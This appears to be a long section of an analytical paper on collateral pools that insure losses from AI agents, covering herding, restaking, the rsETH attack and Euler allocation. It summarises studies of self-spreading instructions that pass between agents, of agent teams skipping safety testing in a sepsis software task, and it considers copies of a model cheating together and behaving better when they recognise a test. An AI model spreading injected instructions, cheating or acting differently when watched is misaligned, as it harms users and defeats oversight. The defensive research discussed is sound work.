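Agents can enlarge one another's losses even when none has been compromised. A trading agent may sell because others are selling, which lowers the price and leads more agents to sell. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by adding to each agent's loss a fraction r of its peers' average loss. (This r is not the pairwise correlation.) If the agents' own losses average $1,000, the reaction adds r × $1,000, the reaction to that adds r² × $1,000, and so on, for a total of $1,000 × 1 / (1 − r). The factor 1 / (1 − r), called the social multiplier, is 2 when r is 0.5 and 2.5 when r is 0.6.

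If r were 0.5 in the running example, the bad update would cost $60,000 per agent instead of $30,000. The formula can't hold for much larger shocks, though. For a shock that makes 60% of agents fail, the formula would give a loss of $120,000 per agent, more than any of them can lose.

As long as r stays constant, following creates no shared risk of its own. It raises the average loss, but in a large pool without common shocks that average is still predictable. Nagaraj and Lee prove that shared risk does arise if agents follow one another more closely under stress, even if every agent runs on a different model and shares no tools or instructions with the others. Suppose r is 0.1 in ordinary years and 0.6 in stressed ones. An average loss of $1,000 becomes $1,111 in an ordinary year and $2,500 in a stressed year, however many agents there are. If more than 0.5% of years are stressed, even a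 very large pool needs about $2,500 per agent, and buying models from more vendors would not reduce that amount.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the rise in r under stress is a conjecture, and they know of no experiment that has tested it. They suggest rerunning existing herding experiments with less time to decide, poorer information or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. Even if they are right, the extra collateral in this example is small compared with the $30,000 that the bad update requires. r would have to reach about 0.97 in stressed years for following alone to require that much.

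Dividing the agents into groups that respond only to their own members reduces this risk slowly. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrations, using 16 groups removed about four-fifths of the excess tail loss. That result assumes that each group comes under stress independently, whereas a market crash would put all 16 under stress at once.

### Do AI agents herd?

The best evidence on how closely agents follow one another comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded a single asset. Each trader received a private hint about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time, could see earlier trades, and chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

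The models acted on their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore their hint and respond to earlier trades, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their hint and traded, they mostly traded against the crowd.

This suggests a low r, at least in calm conditions and for models released in 2025 or earlier. But r also depends on what operators tell their agents. After Hansen and Lee explained when following the crowd would be profitable, the models began to do it, though still reluctantly. Presentation alone also had an effect. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions stated what each colour meant. This suggests that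 agents may be poor at resisting misleading requests.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites one in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. It found no study that measures herding by agents in live markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders picked up human investors' habits and produced price bubbles, and that changing their prompts changed this behaviour. There is therefore no reliable value of r for a pool of trading agents. Even agents that ignore the crowd may not be independent, since their private information may come from the same feed.

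### Experiments on self-spreading instructions

Several research groups have designed instructions that agents pass on to one another, and their results give rough estimates of the chance of transmission. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. They forgot each conversation once it ended, so an instruction survived only if the agent had saved it in a file.

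The first carrier passed the instruction on in 61% of meetings. Later carriers did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved it among their standing instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. An instruction keeps spreading if each carrier passes it to more than one other agent on average, so two meetings per carrier would be enough at 55% and six at 17%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for the instructions that spread best and tested them on agents with nothing else to do. Agents with coding tasks spread them less, mainly because agents that had picked up an instruction lost track of it while working. Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave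 almost total protection, even when the researchers searched again for instructions that would spread among agents with the warning. In real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread instructions, but none was very successful.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes attacks that spread through the work that agents exchange. In simulated populations of 30 agents, the attacks reached 60–80% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running on two other models. The number of compromised agents grew steadily, by about one every two or three time steps, which suggests that the frequency of exchanges limited the spread. Less frequent exchange would give operators more time to respond, but it would reduce the final number of claims only if someone noticed the attack and acted in that time.

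Cleaning up compromised agents helps less if they can be compromised again in the same way. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which, each cycle, every compromised agent contacts five others and has a 5% chance of being cleaned up. With the transmission rates measured in its experiments, the share of agents compromised at any time settles at about 95–97%. The contact and cleanup rates are assumptions, and operators would do much better if they also repaired the weakness that let the infection in. The model still shows why fast cleanup matters. If a compromised agent contacts ten others a day and has a 10% chance of compromising each, b is 2 when the operator takes two days to stop it and 0.5 when the operator takes half a day.

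These experiments show that the branching ratio can exceed 1 with current models, and that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce it. None of them measures the ratio in a working commercial network.

### When agents rely on one another to catch mistakes

Teams of agents can also fail because each member leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. Each agent or team had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

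Software built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

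In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the harm and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This explanation worked less well for the news task. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

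A pool should therefore not count nine agents on one project as nine independent members, and it should not lower their collateral just because they promise to review each other's work. A safety lead with real authority might justify lower collateral, once tests on the operator's own tasks confirm the benefit. That agent needs especially good protection, because an attacker who compromised it could change the other agents' work.

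### Which limits justify lower collateral

A limit on contact saves the most collateral when it lowers the branching ratio from above 1 to below 1. Cutting the ratio from 2 to 1.2 reduces a large outbreak in the running example from 797 claims to 314, and cutting it from 1.2 to 0.8 reduces the average outbreak to five claims. A further cut to 0.4 lowers the average only to about two, but it adds a margin of safety, because an attacker would then have to increase the chance of transmission by 150% to bring the ratio up to 1, compared with 25% at 0.8. A sensible rule would give full credit only if the combined ratio, including persuasion, stays below about 0.5 in tests by determined attackers.

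Shared workspaces are a good place to start, because a single file can connect many agents that never exchange a message. If 100 agents read a file and each has a 2% chance of acting on something harmful in it, b is 2. Giving each group of 20 its own workspace lowers b to about 0.4. Making the files read-only for most agents, or checking changes before others can read them, lowers b further.

Permissions can reduce either the spread of a failure or the loss from each compromised agent. Persuasion is less likely to succeed if an agent treats another agent's request as information and never as an order from its operator. A spending limit doesn't change the spread, but it reduces how much each compromised agent can cost the pool. With a $10,000 limit enforced outside the agent, the 314 claims would total $3.1 million instead of $31.4 million. The pool can give credit for such a limit without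 knowing b, which makes it one of the safest reasons to accept less collateral.

Dividing the pool into separate groups also reduces the number of claims if the attack starts in only one group. For a branching ratio of 2 within each group, the equation gives these approximate figures.

| Number of separate groups | Claims if the attack starts in one group | Claims if it starts in four groups |
|---|---|---|
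| 4 | 199 | 797 |
| 8 | 100 | 398 |
| 16 | 50 | 199 |

An attacker who can start in every group causes 797 claims however many groups there are. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that groups need separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers, so that an attacker has to break into each group independently. The groups must also be unable to message one another. If messages still cross the boundaries and persuasion alone has a ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak can reach at least 31% of the pool, however carefully the operators divide their networks.

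A poisoned package is the obvious way to start in many places at once, and it combines a common shock with contagion. If a shock first compromises a share g of the pool and then spreads, the final share S satisfies

S = 1 − (1 − g) × exp(−bS)

In the starting range, a poisoned package caused 3% of the pool's agents to cause a loss, resulting in 30 claims. If those agents go on to compromise others with a branching ratio of 0.8, the total rises to about 116 claims, and with a ratio of 1.2 it rises to about 400. Dividing the pool into groups would barely change either total if the package had reached members of every group and the branching ratio within each group stayed the same. The pool should therefore check the groups against its inventory and calculate collateral as if an attack could start in every group that shares a supplier.

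## Keeping the collateral from failing with the agents

All the funds in the calculations so far held dollars, which keep their value in a crisis. Real pools may hold other assets, because operators prefer to post what they already own, such as tokens from the network their agents work on or shares in a model provider. A bad update that makes the agents fail can also lower the price of those assets.

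### Wrong-way risk

Banks have long had to manage wrong-way risk, the tendency of collateral to lose value in the same events that create claims on it. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), which sets international guidelines for banks, distinguishes a general form from a specific one. General wrong-way risk comes from the market as a whole. For example, a crash can cause losses for trading agents and cut the value of the ether their operators have posted. Specific wrong-way risk comes from a direct link between the collateral and whoever posted it, as when an agent network's operators post that network's own token.

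Suppose the pool in the running example holds its $30 million in such a token, and the token falls 60% when the bad update strikes. The fund is then worth $12 million, which pays 120 of the 300 claims. To have $30 million left after the fall, the pool must start with

$30 million / (1 − 0.6) = $75 million

This comes to $75,000 per agent, so pooling saves only a quarter of the $100,000 each operator would need for a separate cash bond.

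The timing of the fall matters more than its size. If the token had a 1% yearly chance of falling 60% for reasons unrelated to the update, the fall and the update would coincide in about one year in 10,000. In nearly all other years with a fall, the remaining $12 million would easily cover the usual seven or so claims, so the pool would need almost no extra collateral. Records of how much a token's price moves don't show whether it would fall when the agents fail, so the pool's operators have to work out what such a failure would do to the price.

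### Selling in a crisis

The $75 million is enough only if the pool can sell at the market price. If its own sales push the price down by another fifth, it needs $30 million / (0.4 × 0.8), or about $94 million. Other holders may be selling at the same time, and the pool may not find buyers.

Few buyers bid in the March 2020 collateral auctions at MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. Its customers borrowed Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, against ether and other assets. When the value of a customer's collateral fell too low, the system auctioned it for Dai to automated bidders called keepers. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that ether lost more than half its value within 36 hours, triggering 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 loans. Only about four keepers were active. One had technical trouble on the congested network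 and another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost nothing and often won. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, bidders got more than $8 million of ether for zero Dai.

The auctions left a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. MakerDAO covered it by creating 20,980 units of MKR, the token whose holders vote on how the system is run, and selling them for 5.3 million Dai. This backstop also carried wrong-way risk, because the price of MKR depends on confidence in MakerDAO. It worked for a shortfall of this size, but a much larger one would have required selling many more tokens, probably at a lower price.

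### Promising the same dollar twice

Collateral can also fall short without losing value if its owner has pledged it to someone else. Ethereum validators, who check transactions, lock up ether that they forfeit if they break the rules. Restaking lets them earn extra fees by pledging the same ether to guarantee other services. An operator could similarly use one stake to back a trading agent, a payment agent and a coding agent.

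*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2026) compares dividing a stake among services with promising all of it to each. If three services each rely on a third of a $30 million stake, their claims can't exceed $30 million in total. If each relies on the whole stake, the claims can reach $90 million, and each service may recover only a third of what it is owed.

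Reusing one stake across several services pools their risks, so it is safe only if the services seldom fail together. Zhang and colleagues show that promising the whole stake to each of n equally risky services makes the variance of total claims n² times as large as dividing it equally, or nine times as large for three services. In their simulation with the strongest common causes of failure, relaxing the limit on reuse multiplied rewards by 2.47 but multiplied average claims in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. The data were artificial, so these figures could be quite different in a real network.

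### How far a loss can spread through shared stakes

Losing some shared stake weakens every service that relied on it, which may tempt other validators to attack. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) calculates how much spare stake is needed to contain the damage.

In their model, each validator has a stake and each service has a known value to an attacker. Corrupting a service requires validators who hold a certain fraction of the stake behind it, such as a third. A group attacks if it holds enough stake to corrupt some set of services and the total profit exceeds the stake it would forfeit. In one of their examples, three validators with one unit of stake each can corrupt four services for a total profit of four units. The attack is profitable because validators who attack several services at once forfeit their stake only once, as *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025)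 also points out.

Now suppose a software fault destroys a fraction ψ of all the stake. Durvasula and Roughgarden require a spare margin, γ, before the fault. For every set of services, and every group of validators able to corrupt them all,

(1 + γ) × profit from the attack ≤ stake of the group

If this holds, the total share of stake lost, including the initial shock and any chain of attacks that follows, is less than

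(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

To prove the bound, let D be the stake that the fault destroys and B the combined stake of all later attackers. The attackers act only if their profit exceeds B. Before the fault, they and the validators who lost their stake could together have corrupted the same services, so (1 + γ) × profit was at most B + D. Therefore (1 + γ) × B is less than B + D, so B is less than D / γ. Adding the initial loss D gives the bound.

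With a 10% margin, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake can't grow beyond 1.1%. The shocks that matter for a pool of agents are larger. The next table includes losses of 3% and 30%. These are the losses the poisoned package and the bad update would cause if all agents had equal stakes and those that failed forfeited everything.

| Spare margin | Most that can be lost after a 0.1% shock | After a 3% shock | After a 30% shock |
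|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 33% | everything |
| 50% | 0.3% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 6% | 60% |
| 300% | 0.13% | 4% | 40% |

Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove that no tighter bound is possible in general. With no margin, a tiny shock can lead to the loss of all the stake. Suppose two validators with stakes of $1 million and $99 million guard a service worth $100 million to an attacker, and corrupting it takes all the stake behind it. Together they have no reason to attack, because they would lose as much as they gained. If the small stake disappears, the other validator can gain $100 million by giving up $99 million.

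The bound holds only for attackers who want a profit and lose their full stake. Agents that fail because of a bad update aren't weighing profit against loss, so the bound can limit the attacks that follow but not the update's direct damage. It also doesn't cover a saboteur willing to lose money. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) notes that when a service confiscates only part of a stake, splitting the stake among several identities may change an attacker's incentives.

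The model also takes attack profits as given and leaves out price changes. If the stake is a token that falls 60% while the profit stays the same in dollars, keeping a 10% margin after the fall requires initial stakes worth 2.75 times the profit (1.1 / 0.4), which is a starting margin of 175%.

A pool would also struggle to check the condition because the margin a service needs can depend on any number of other services, according to *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024). Durvasula and Roughgarden give an example with three validators, each with a stake of one, and three services, each worth one to an attacker. Each validator guards two services, so every service is backed by twice its value in stake. If one validator disappears, the other two can gain three and lose only two by corrupting all three services, including the one that the missing validator never guarded. They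 also derive a guarantee that a group of services can check for itself, but it protects only the stake of validators who serve nobody outside the group. A cautious pool would likewise count only stake that nobody else can claim.

### The attack on rsETH

Liquid restaking adds another promise. A company collects deposits of ether, restakes them and gives depositors a token that they can sell or borrow against. Kelp issues one such token, rsETH. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes what happened to rsETH at Aave, a blockchain lending service.

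On 18 April 2026 an attacker forged a message on the bridge that moved rsETH between blockchains. The message's route needed approval from only one verifier, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH without any being cancelled on the sending blockchain. The attacker posted 89,567 of the tokens, valued at $221 million, as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million of other tokens. The forgery had also removed most of the backing for rsETH on other blockchains, so the same event caused Aave's losses and reduced the value of the collateral meant to cover them.

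The amount of unpaid loans depended on how Kelp would divide the loss among rsETH holders. If all holders shared it, Aave calculated, rsETH would fall 15% and leave $123.7 million of loans unpaid. If it fell only on holders outside the main Ethereum blockchain, their tokens would lose 74% and unpaid loans would reach $230.1 million. Many customers had borrowed up to 95% of their collateral's value, so even a 15% fall would leave as little as $85 of collateral for every $95 they owed.

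That same month, *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (Sevim, 2026) concluded that bridges posed no systemic risk to restaking at the current size of Renzo, one of Kelp's competitors. The finding covered only Renzo, and Sevim called for more work on the growing links between protocols.

Aave's backstop consisted of depositors who had agreed, in return for rewards, to absorb losses in its main Ethereum market. Their stakes were worth $54 million, but the part of the market they covered had up to $91.8 million of unpaid loans. Within two days, the owners of about 80% of those stakes had started the 20-day notice period for withdrawal. Aave's service providers recommended freezing the backstop so that nobody could withdraw. The stakes were also claims on ether that Aave had already lent out in full, so Aave couldn't readily turn them into ether.

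Aave's treasury was worth $181 million, including $54 million in its own token, AAVE. The Defiant (2026) reported that the token fell more than 18% in the first 24 hours, while the value of deposits dropped by roughly $6 billion. Other firms then offered help. Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026) put the remaining gap on 24 April at about 89,500 ether, against public pledges of 43,500. Most of the pledged amount was a proposed loan to Aave, partly secured by AAVE tokens.

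### Why members run

Members of an agent pool could have the same reason to leave, even if the pool holds only cash. Suppose a flaw in a popular model becomes public on Monday and the claims arrive on Friday. If 400 of the 1,000 members withdraw their $30,000 stakes in between, the pool has $18 million left to pay $30 million of claims. The remaining members lose their stakes, and victims receive 60% of what they are owed. Even a member whose own agent is safe does better by leaving early. The pool can't prevent these withdrawals by keeping the flaw secret, because operators need to know about it to protect their agents.

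### Choosing and discounting assets

Banks don't accept a borrower's own shares as collateral for its debt. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) exclude securities issued by the borrower or a related company because they offer little protection. A pool should similarly refuse its own token, its members' tokens and shares in the providers of their models. Cash and short-term government debt are safer. The pool should also list what each asset depends on, including any bridge or custodian, just as it lists what its agents depend on. Aave's loss in April came through an asset it had accepted, even though its own software worked as designed.

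This rule is expensive for an operator who owns plenty of tokens but little cash. Posting cash costs the $1,500 a year calculated earlier, whereas posting tokens that the operator meant to keep anyway costs much less. The pool could compromise by accepting tokens for up to a quarter of the fund. The fund would then need to start at about $35 million to absorb a 60% fall in the tokens' value.

The pool applies a discount, called a haircut, to any asset that can fall in price. With a 40% discount, $100 of the asset counts as $60 of collateral. One formula in the BIS bank rules sets a 40% discount for real estate and several other kinds of property. The pool should base its discount on the price it expects during a shared failure, after allowing for the time and cost of selling. The table shows what happens if the pool needs $30 million and the asset falls 60%. The yearly cost assumes members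 give up 5% on everything they post.

| Discount | Posted per agent | Share of claims paid after the fall | Yearly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $37,500 | 50% | $1,875 |
| 40% | $50,000 | 67% | $2,500 |
| 50% | $60,000 | 80% | $3,000 |
| 60% | $75,000 | 100% | $3,750 |

A new token has no history of shared failures, so the pool's scenarios must come from other assets. Ether's fall of more than 50% in 36 hours and the 15–74% losses that Aave modelled for rsETH are reasonable starting points.

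A lower initial discount is risky even if the pool can demand more collateral when prices fall, because the pool would have to ask every member at once, including those whose agents had just failed. The Basel Committee notes that the investment firm Archegos collapsed when it couldn't meet an enormous demand for more collateral.

### Slowing withdrawals

An exit delay keeps a departing member's stake available for claims from events that have already begun. *ELIP-002*, a proposal for EigenLayer, the largest restaking system, sets the delay at 14 days. A 20-day delay would stop the run in the example above, because the claims arrive within a week. But it wouldn't cover a slow theft, such as the one at LiteLLM, where the attacker used a key almost five months after it had leaked.

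At 5% a year, locking up a $30,000 stake for 20 more days costs a member about $82, and for 150 more days about $616. Members also bear the risk of new claims during the delay, and of falling prices if they posted anything other than cash. The pool can limit the cost by returning most of the stake after a few weeks and holding a small part for longer.

A freeze like the one Aave considered is harsher, because members can't know when it will end. In Aave's system it would also have switched off automatic payments from the backstop, so any payout would have needed a vote. A pool that reserves the power to freeze should state in advance when it can do so and for how long, or nervous members may leave at the first rumour.

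The pool must be able to turn its assets into cash quickly, even though its members should leave slowly. Staked ether can't always be turned into cash quickly. Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum’s $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*, reports that the queue to withdraw it passed $2 billion in October 2026, after the wallet company MetaMask began precautionary withdrawals. Ethereum itself was working normally. A pool that held staked ether would have had to join that queue, or sell its claim to somebody willing to wait, before it could pay victims.

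### Recording who else can claim a stake

For each stake, the pool should record who holds it, who else can take it and under what conditions, and who gets paid first. EigenLayer now does part of this automatically. According to EigenCloud's *Unique Stake*, operators assign slices of their stake to particular services, and only the service that receives a slice can confiscate it. In an example from EigenLayer's *The Mechanics of Allocating and Slashing Unique Stake*, an operator with 100 tokens assigns 30, 25 and 20 to three services and leaves 25 free. A pool that joined later could count on at most those 25.

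Members who pledge their stake exclusively cannot earn fees on it elsewhere. *Restaking después de la fiebre* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that restaking earns hardly any fees, so they currently give up little.

Ordinary bank accounts and shares have no such automatic record, so an operator could promise the same account to two pools. The pool therefore needs a custodian to hold the assets in its name and a lawyer to confirm that it can take them promptly in every country where a member operates, and members pay for both. Until that work is complete, the pool should count the stake as zero.

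## Dividing the extra collateral among members

The bad update raises the collateral needed for the running example's 1,000 agents from $1.9 million to about $30 million, and the members have to provide the difference. Dividing it equally is fair if every member has the same 30% chance of failing in a shock year, as we have assumed so far. But most pools will also have members that the update can't reach.

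### Why an equal charge fails

Suppose 500 members run on the shared model and each has a 30% chance of failing in a shock year. The other 500 are isolated from the shock and have a 1% chance of failing in any year. Every member's overall yearly chance of failing is still 1%. If the pool holds its expected shortfall (ES) at 99.5%, it needs enough collateral to cover about 163 claims, the average in the worse half of shock years. That comes to $16,300 per member.

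In a separate pool of 500, the isolated members would each need to post only about $2,500, because nothing makes them fail together. If locked money costs 5% a year, each would save about $690 a year by leaving. As they leave, the equal charge rises for those who stay.

| Members on the shared model | Isolated members | Equal charge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $16,300 |
| 500 | 250 | $21,400 |
| 500 | 100 | $26,500 |
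| 500 | 0 | $31,600 |

Each increase gives the remaining isolated members a stronger reason to leave. Members on the shared model stay because $16,300 is about half of what they would need in a pool of their own. The low price also attracts more operators who use that model, so the pool becomes more concentrated and more expensive.

Insurers call this adverse selection. Trout and colleagues think the risk of it is high in AI insurance, because operators know much more about their agents than insurers do, and careful operators who see that they are overcharged don't buy. They also warn that agents of the same type can differ greatly. Two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike on an application form, although only one has strong output filters and human oversight. A pool that charges by vendor alone would still overcharge the careful operators on each model, so it should also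 test how often each operator's agents fail.

### Charging for the pool's worst years

A better rule charges each member its average loss in the pool's worst years:

charge for a member = that member's average loss in the worst 0.5% of years for the whole pool

The pool's loss in any year is the sum of its members' losses, so these charges add up exactly to the pool's ES. With 500 members of each kind, the worst 0.5% of years are the worse half of shock years. A member on the shared model fails in 31.6% of those years and owes $31,600, while an isolated member fails in 1.08% and owes $1,080. Both percentages are slightly higher than the members' chances of failing in shock years overall, because the worse half contains the years with more failures.

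This method is called Euler allocation, after a theorem by Leonhard Euler. The theorem applies because doubling every member's possible losses would double the pool's ES. It splits the total into one part per member, equal to the member's size multiplied by the rate at which the total grows with that size. If one member's possible losses grow by 1%, the pool's loss in each of its worst years grows by 1% of that member's loss that year, so ES grows by 1% of the member's average loss in those years. The member's part is therefore that average loss. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) gives the general formula and its technical conditions.

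*Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework* also summarises arguments that the rule is fair. Denault derived it in 2001 using game theory, by asking which charges would give no group of members a reason to leave. Kalkbrener showed in 2005 that, under some technical conditions, it is the only rule that never charges a member more than it would need alone. The example fits both results. Isolated members owe $1,080 instead of the $2,500 they would need in their own pool, and members on the shared model owe about $31,600 either way, so neither group gains by leaving.

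*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) shows that charges based on value at risk (VaR) do not rise steadily with risk. In the example, suppose the shock's yearly chance were 0.4%, just too rare to affect the VaR at 99.5%. The charges would then depend only on ordinary years, when members on the shared model fail slightly less often than the others because part of their 1% chance of failure comes from shock years. Members on the shared model would owe about 12% less than isolated members, although only they could ruin the pool.

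The pool can simulate 100,000 years, keep the 500 with the largest total losses, and average each member's losses over them. With only 500 years to average, the result for a single isolated member would typically be off by about $440, so the pool should average the charges of all members with the same dependencies.

### How the charges change as members join, leave or switch

The next table keeps the pool at 1,000 agents and changes how many of them run on the shared model.

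| Members on the shared model | Total collateral | Charge on the shared model | Charge if isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31.2 million | $31,200 | $1,050 (for a newcomer) |
| 500 | $16.3 million | $31,600 | $1,080 |
| 100 | $4.3 million | $33,100 | $1,140 |
| 10 | $2.0 million | $5,000 | $2,000 |

The charge on the shared model stays above $31,000 until so few members use it that a bad update no longer dominates the pool's worst years. When only ten members use it, a bad update causes about three extra claims, which is less than the usual year-to-year variation in claims.

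Suppose 200 of the 500 isolated members switch to the shared model. The pool then needs $22.3 million, which is $6 million more. Each of the 200 owes about $30,300 more, which covers almost exactly that increase, and the other members' charges barely change. If the pool charged all members equally, each would owe $6,000 more. A member should add the extra collateral before it switches, because the vendor could release a bad update the next day.

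*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* recommends judging a new investment by the capital it is expected to need over its lifetime, not only by today's portfolio. Similarly, a pool that accepts members for a year should set their charges using the mix of models it expects during that year.

Two popular models cause a different problem. Suppose 600 members use model A and 400 use model B, and each model has an independent 1% chance each year of an update that makes 30% of its users fail. A has such an update in nearly all of the worst 0.5% of years. A's users therefore owe about $31,500 and B's about $1,300, even though a bad update to B would cause about 124 claims. If 200 members moved from A to B, the two charges would swap.

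The pool could avoid such jumps by still basing the total on the worst 0.5% of years but dividing it according to losses in the worst 2%, which include the failures of both models. Every member would then owe about $19,400. This is more stable but removes the reward for choosing the less popular model.

### Deterring many agents at once

Euler charges are meant to ensure that there is enough money for victims, and they may still leave cheating profitable. A stake deters a breach if

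chance of detection × stake lost ≥ gain from the breach

Suppose one operator owns the whole $1.9 million fund and runs every agent it covers. If a single agent could gain $20,000 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected loss of $950,000 is more than enough to deter it. But if 300 copies of the agent cheat together, they gain $6 million. The expected loss is still at most $950,000, and deterring them would take a stake of $12 million.

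A pool with many owners deters even less, because each operator risks only its own share. To deter the same breach, the pool must be able to take $40,000 of the operator's own money for each agent. That is again $12 million for 300 agents, so pooling does not reduce the collateral needed for deterrence. The Euler charges of $31,600 and $1,080 are both below $40,000, so the pool would need a further deposit from each operator or a limit on how much an agent can gain.

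Detection may also be less likely than 50%. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) found that more than 75% of punishable acts on Ethereum had escaped slashing. He and Li were still investigating whether Ethereum's incentives or a software bug caused this. With a 25% chance of detection, each agent would have to stake $80,000.

However, copies can make detection easier. If each of the 300 has an independent 50% chance of being caught, at least one almost certainly will be. If the pool responds to one proven breach by checking every agent with the same model and instructions, it could catch nearly all of them, and $20,000 per agent would then be enough.

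### When copies of one model choose alike

Copies are most likely to make the same choice when they have the same instructions, face the same opportunity and have little randomness in their output. *Shared Item-Level Error* found strongly correlated errors, but it tested numerical estimates, so it is only indirect evidence about whether copies would cheat together.

Incentives also push copies towards the same choice. If the gain, the stake and the chance of detection are the same for all 300, a calculation that favours cheating for one favours it for all. Different instructions can lead copies to act differently. A copy told to maximise trading profit may take an opportunity that a copy told to ask a person about anything unusual refers to its operator.

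Many copies can take the opportunity without communicating or agreeing on a plan. If each independently has a 10% chance of taking it, about 30 of the 300 will, and their combined gain is $600,000. If the chance is 95%, about 285 will. The pool can estimate this chance by giving test copies the members' real instructions and offering them a fake opportunity, although a capable model may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

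The agent doesn't own the stake, so the threat of losing it may not affect how the agent behaves. The threat mainly influences the operator, who chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what the agent may do. It can influence the agent directly only if training or instructions make the agent take its operator's losses into account, and an attacker who has taken control of the agent can override both.

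### Ethereum's correlation penalty

On Ethereum, one company can run thousands of validators with the same software. The network slashes validators that contradict themselves, for example by signing two conflicting votes, and takes more from each when many do it at about the same time. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* justifies correlation penalties like this one on the grounds that a large operator is likely to repeat a mistake across all its validators, however it divides its money among them. Penalising simultaneous faults therefore reaches large operators even though the network has no record of who owns which validator.

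The current rule took effect with an upgrade in May 2025. Ethereum's *Electra* specification sets an immediate penalty of 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, or about 0.008 ether for the minimum stake of 32. The correlation penalty follows 18 days later:

penalty = 3 × B × X / T, up to a maximum of B

B is the validator's own stake, X is all the stake slashed within the time window, and T is all the active stake on the network. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, the window runs from 18 days before the validator's offence to 18 days after it, so later slashings can increase an early offender's penalty. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) gives the active stake at the end of September, which can be used to calculate the penalties below.

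| Share of the network's stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty on a 32-ether validator |
|---|---|
| One validator alone | 0.00007 ether |
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | the entire stake |

Splitting a stake into smaller accounts doesn't change the total correlation penalty if all the accounts offend together. One validator with 2,048 ether would pay about 0.29 ether, and 64 validators with 32 ether each would pay the same amount in total.

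A slashed validator also pays penalties for missing its duties until it can withdraw, 36 days after the offence. eth2book put these penalties at up to 0.083 ether when the network had 500,000 validators. A lone offender therefore loses less than 0.3% of its stake in total.

Mass slashings have been small and accidental. In February 2021, a technical fault at the company Staked cost 75 validators about 18 ether in total, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021). That is close to the immediate penalty at the time, which was 0.25 ether per validator.

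On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators within about an hour and a half. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes 39 of the slashings to a maintenance mistake by the validators' operator, Ankr, which ran the same validators in two places at once and so caused them to sign conflicting votes. If each validator had 32 ether, the correlation penalty was only about 0.003 ether each. The cause of the remaining slashing was still under investigation, but SSV Network found no sign that its software was at fault.

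Unlock Blockchain put the number of validators slashed since 2020 at fewer than 500 of 1.2 million. eth2book attributes all but one of the known cases to operators who ran the same keys on two machines. It adds that nobody paid a correlation penalty under the earlier rule, which rounded the penalty down to whole ether. The severe penalties in the lower half of the table have never been imposed, so we can't tell from Ethereum's record whether they deter a large attack.

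### Punishing the victims of a software bug

An honest operator can lose an entire stake because of a bug in widely used software. Defenders of the penalty usually argue that the operator chose software that many others were using. The same bug in less common software would have affected fewer validators and cost each of them less, so the rule rewards operators for diversifying.

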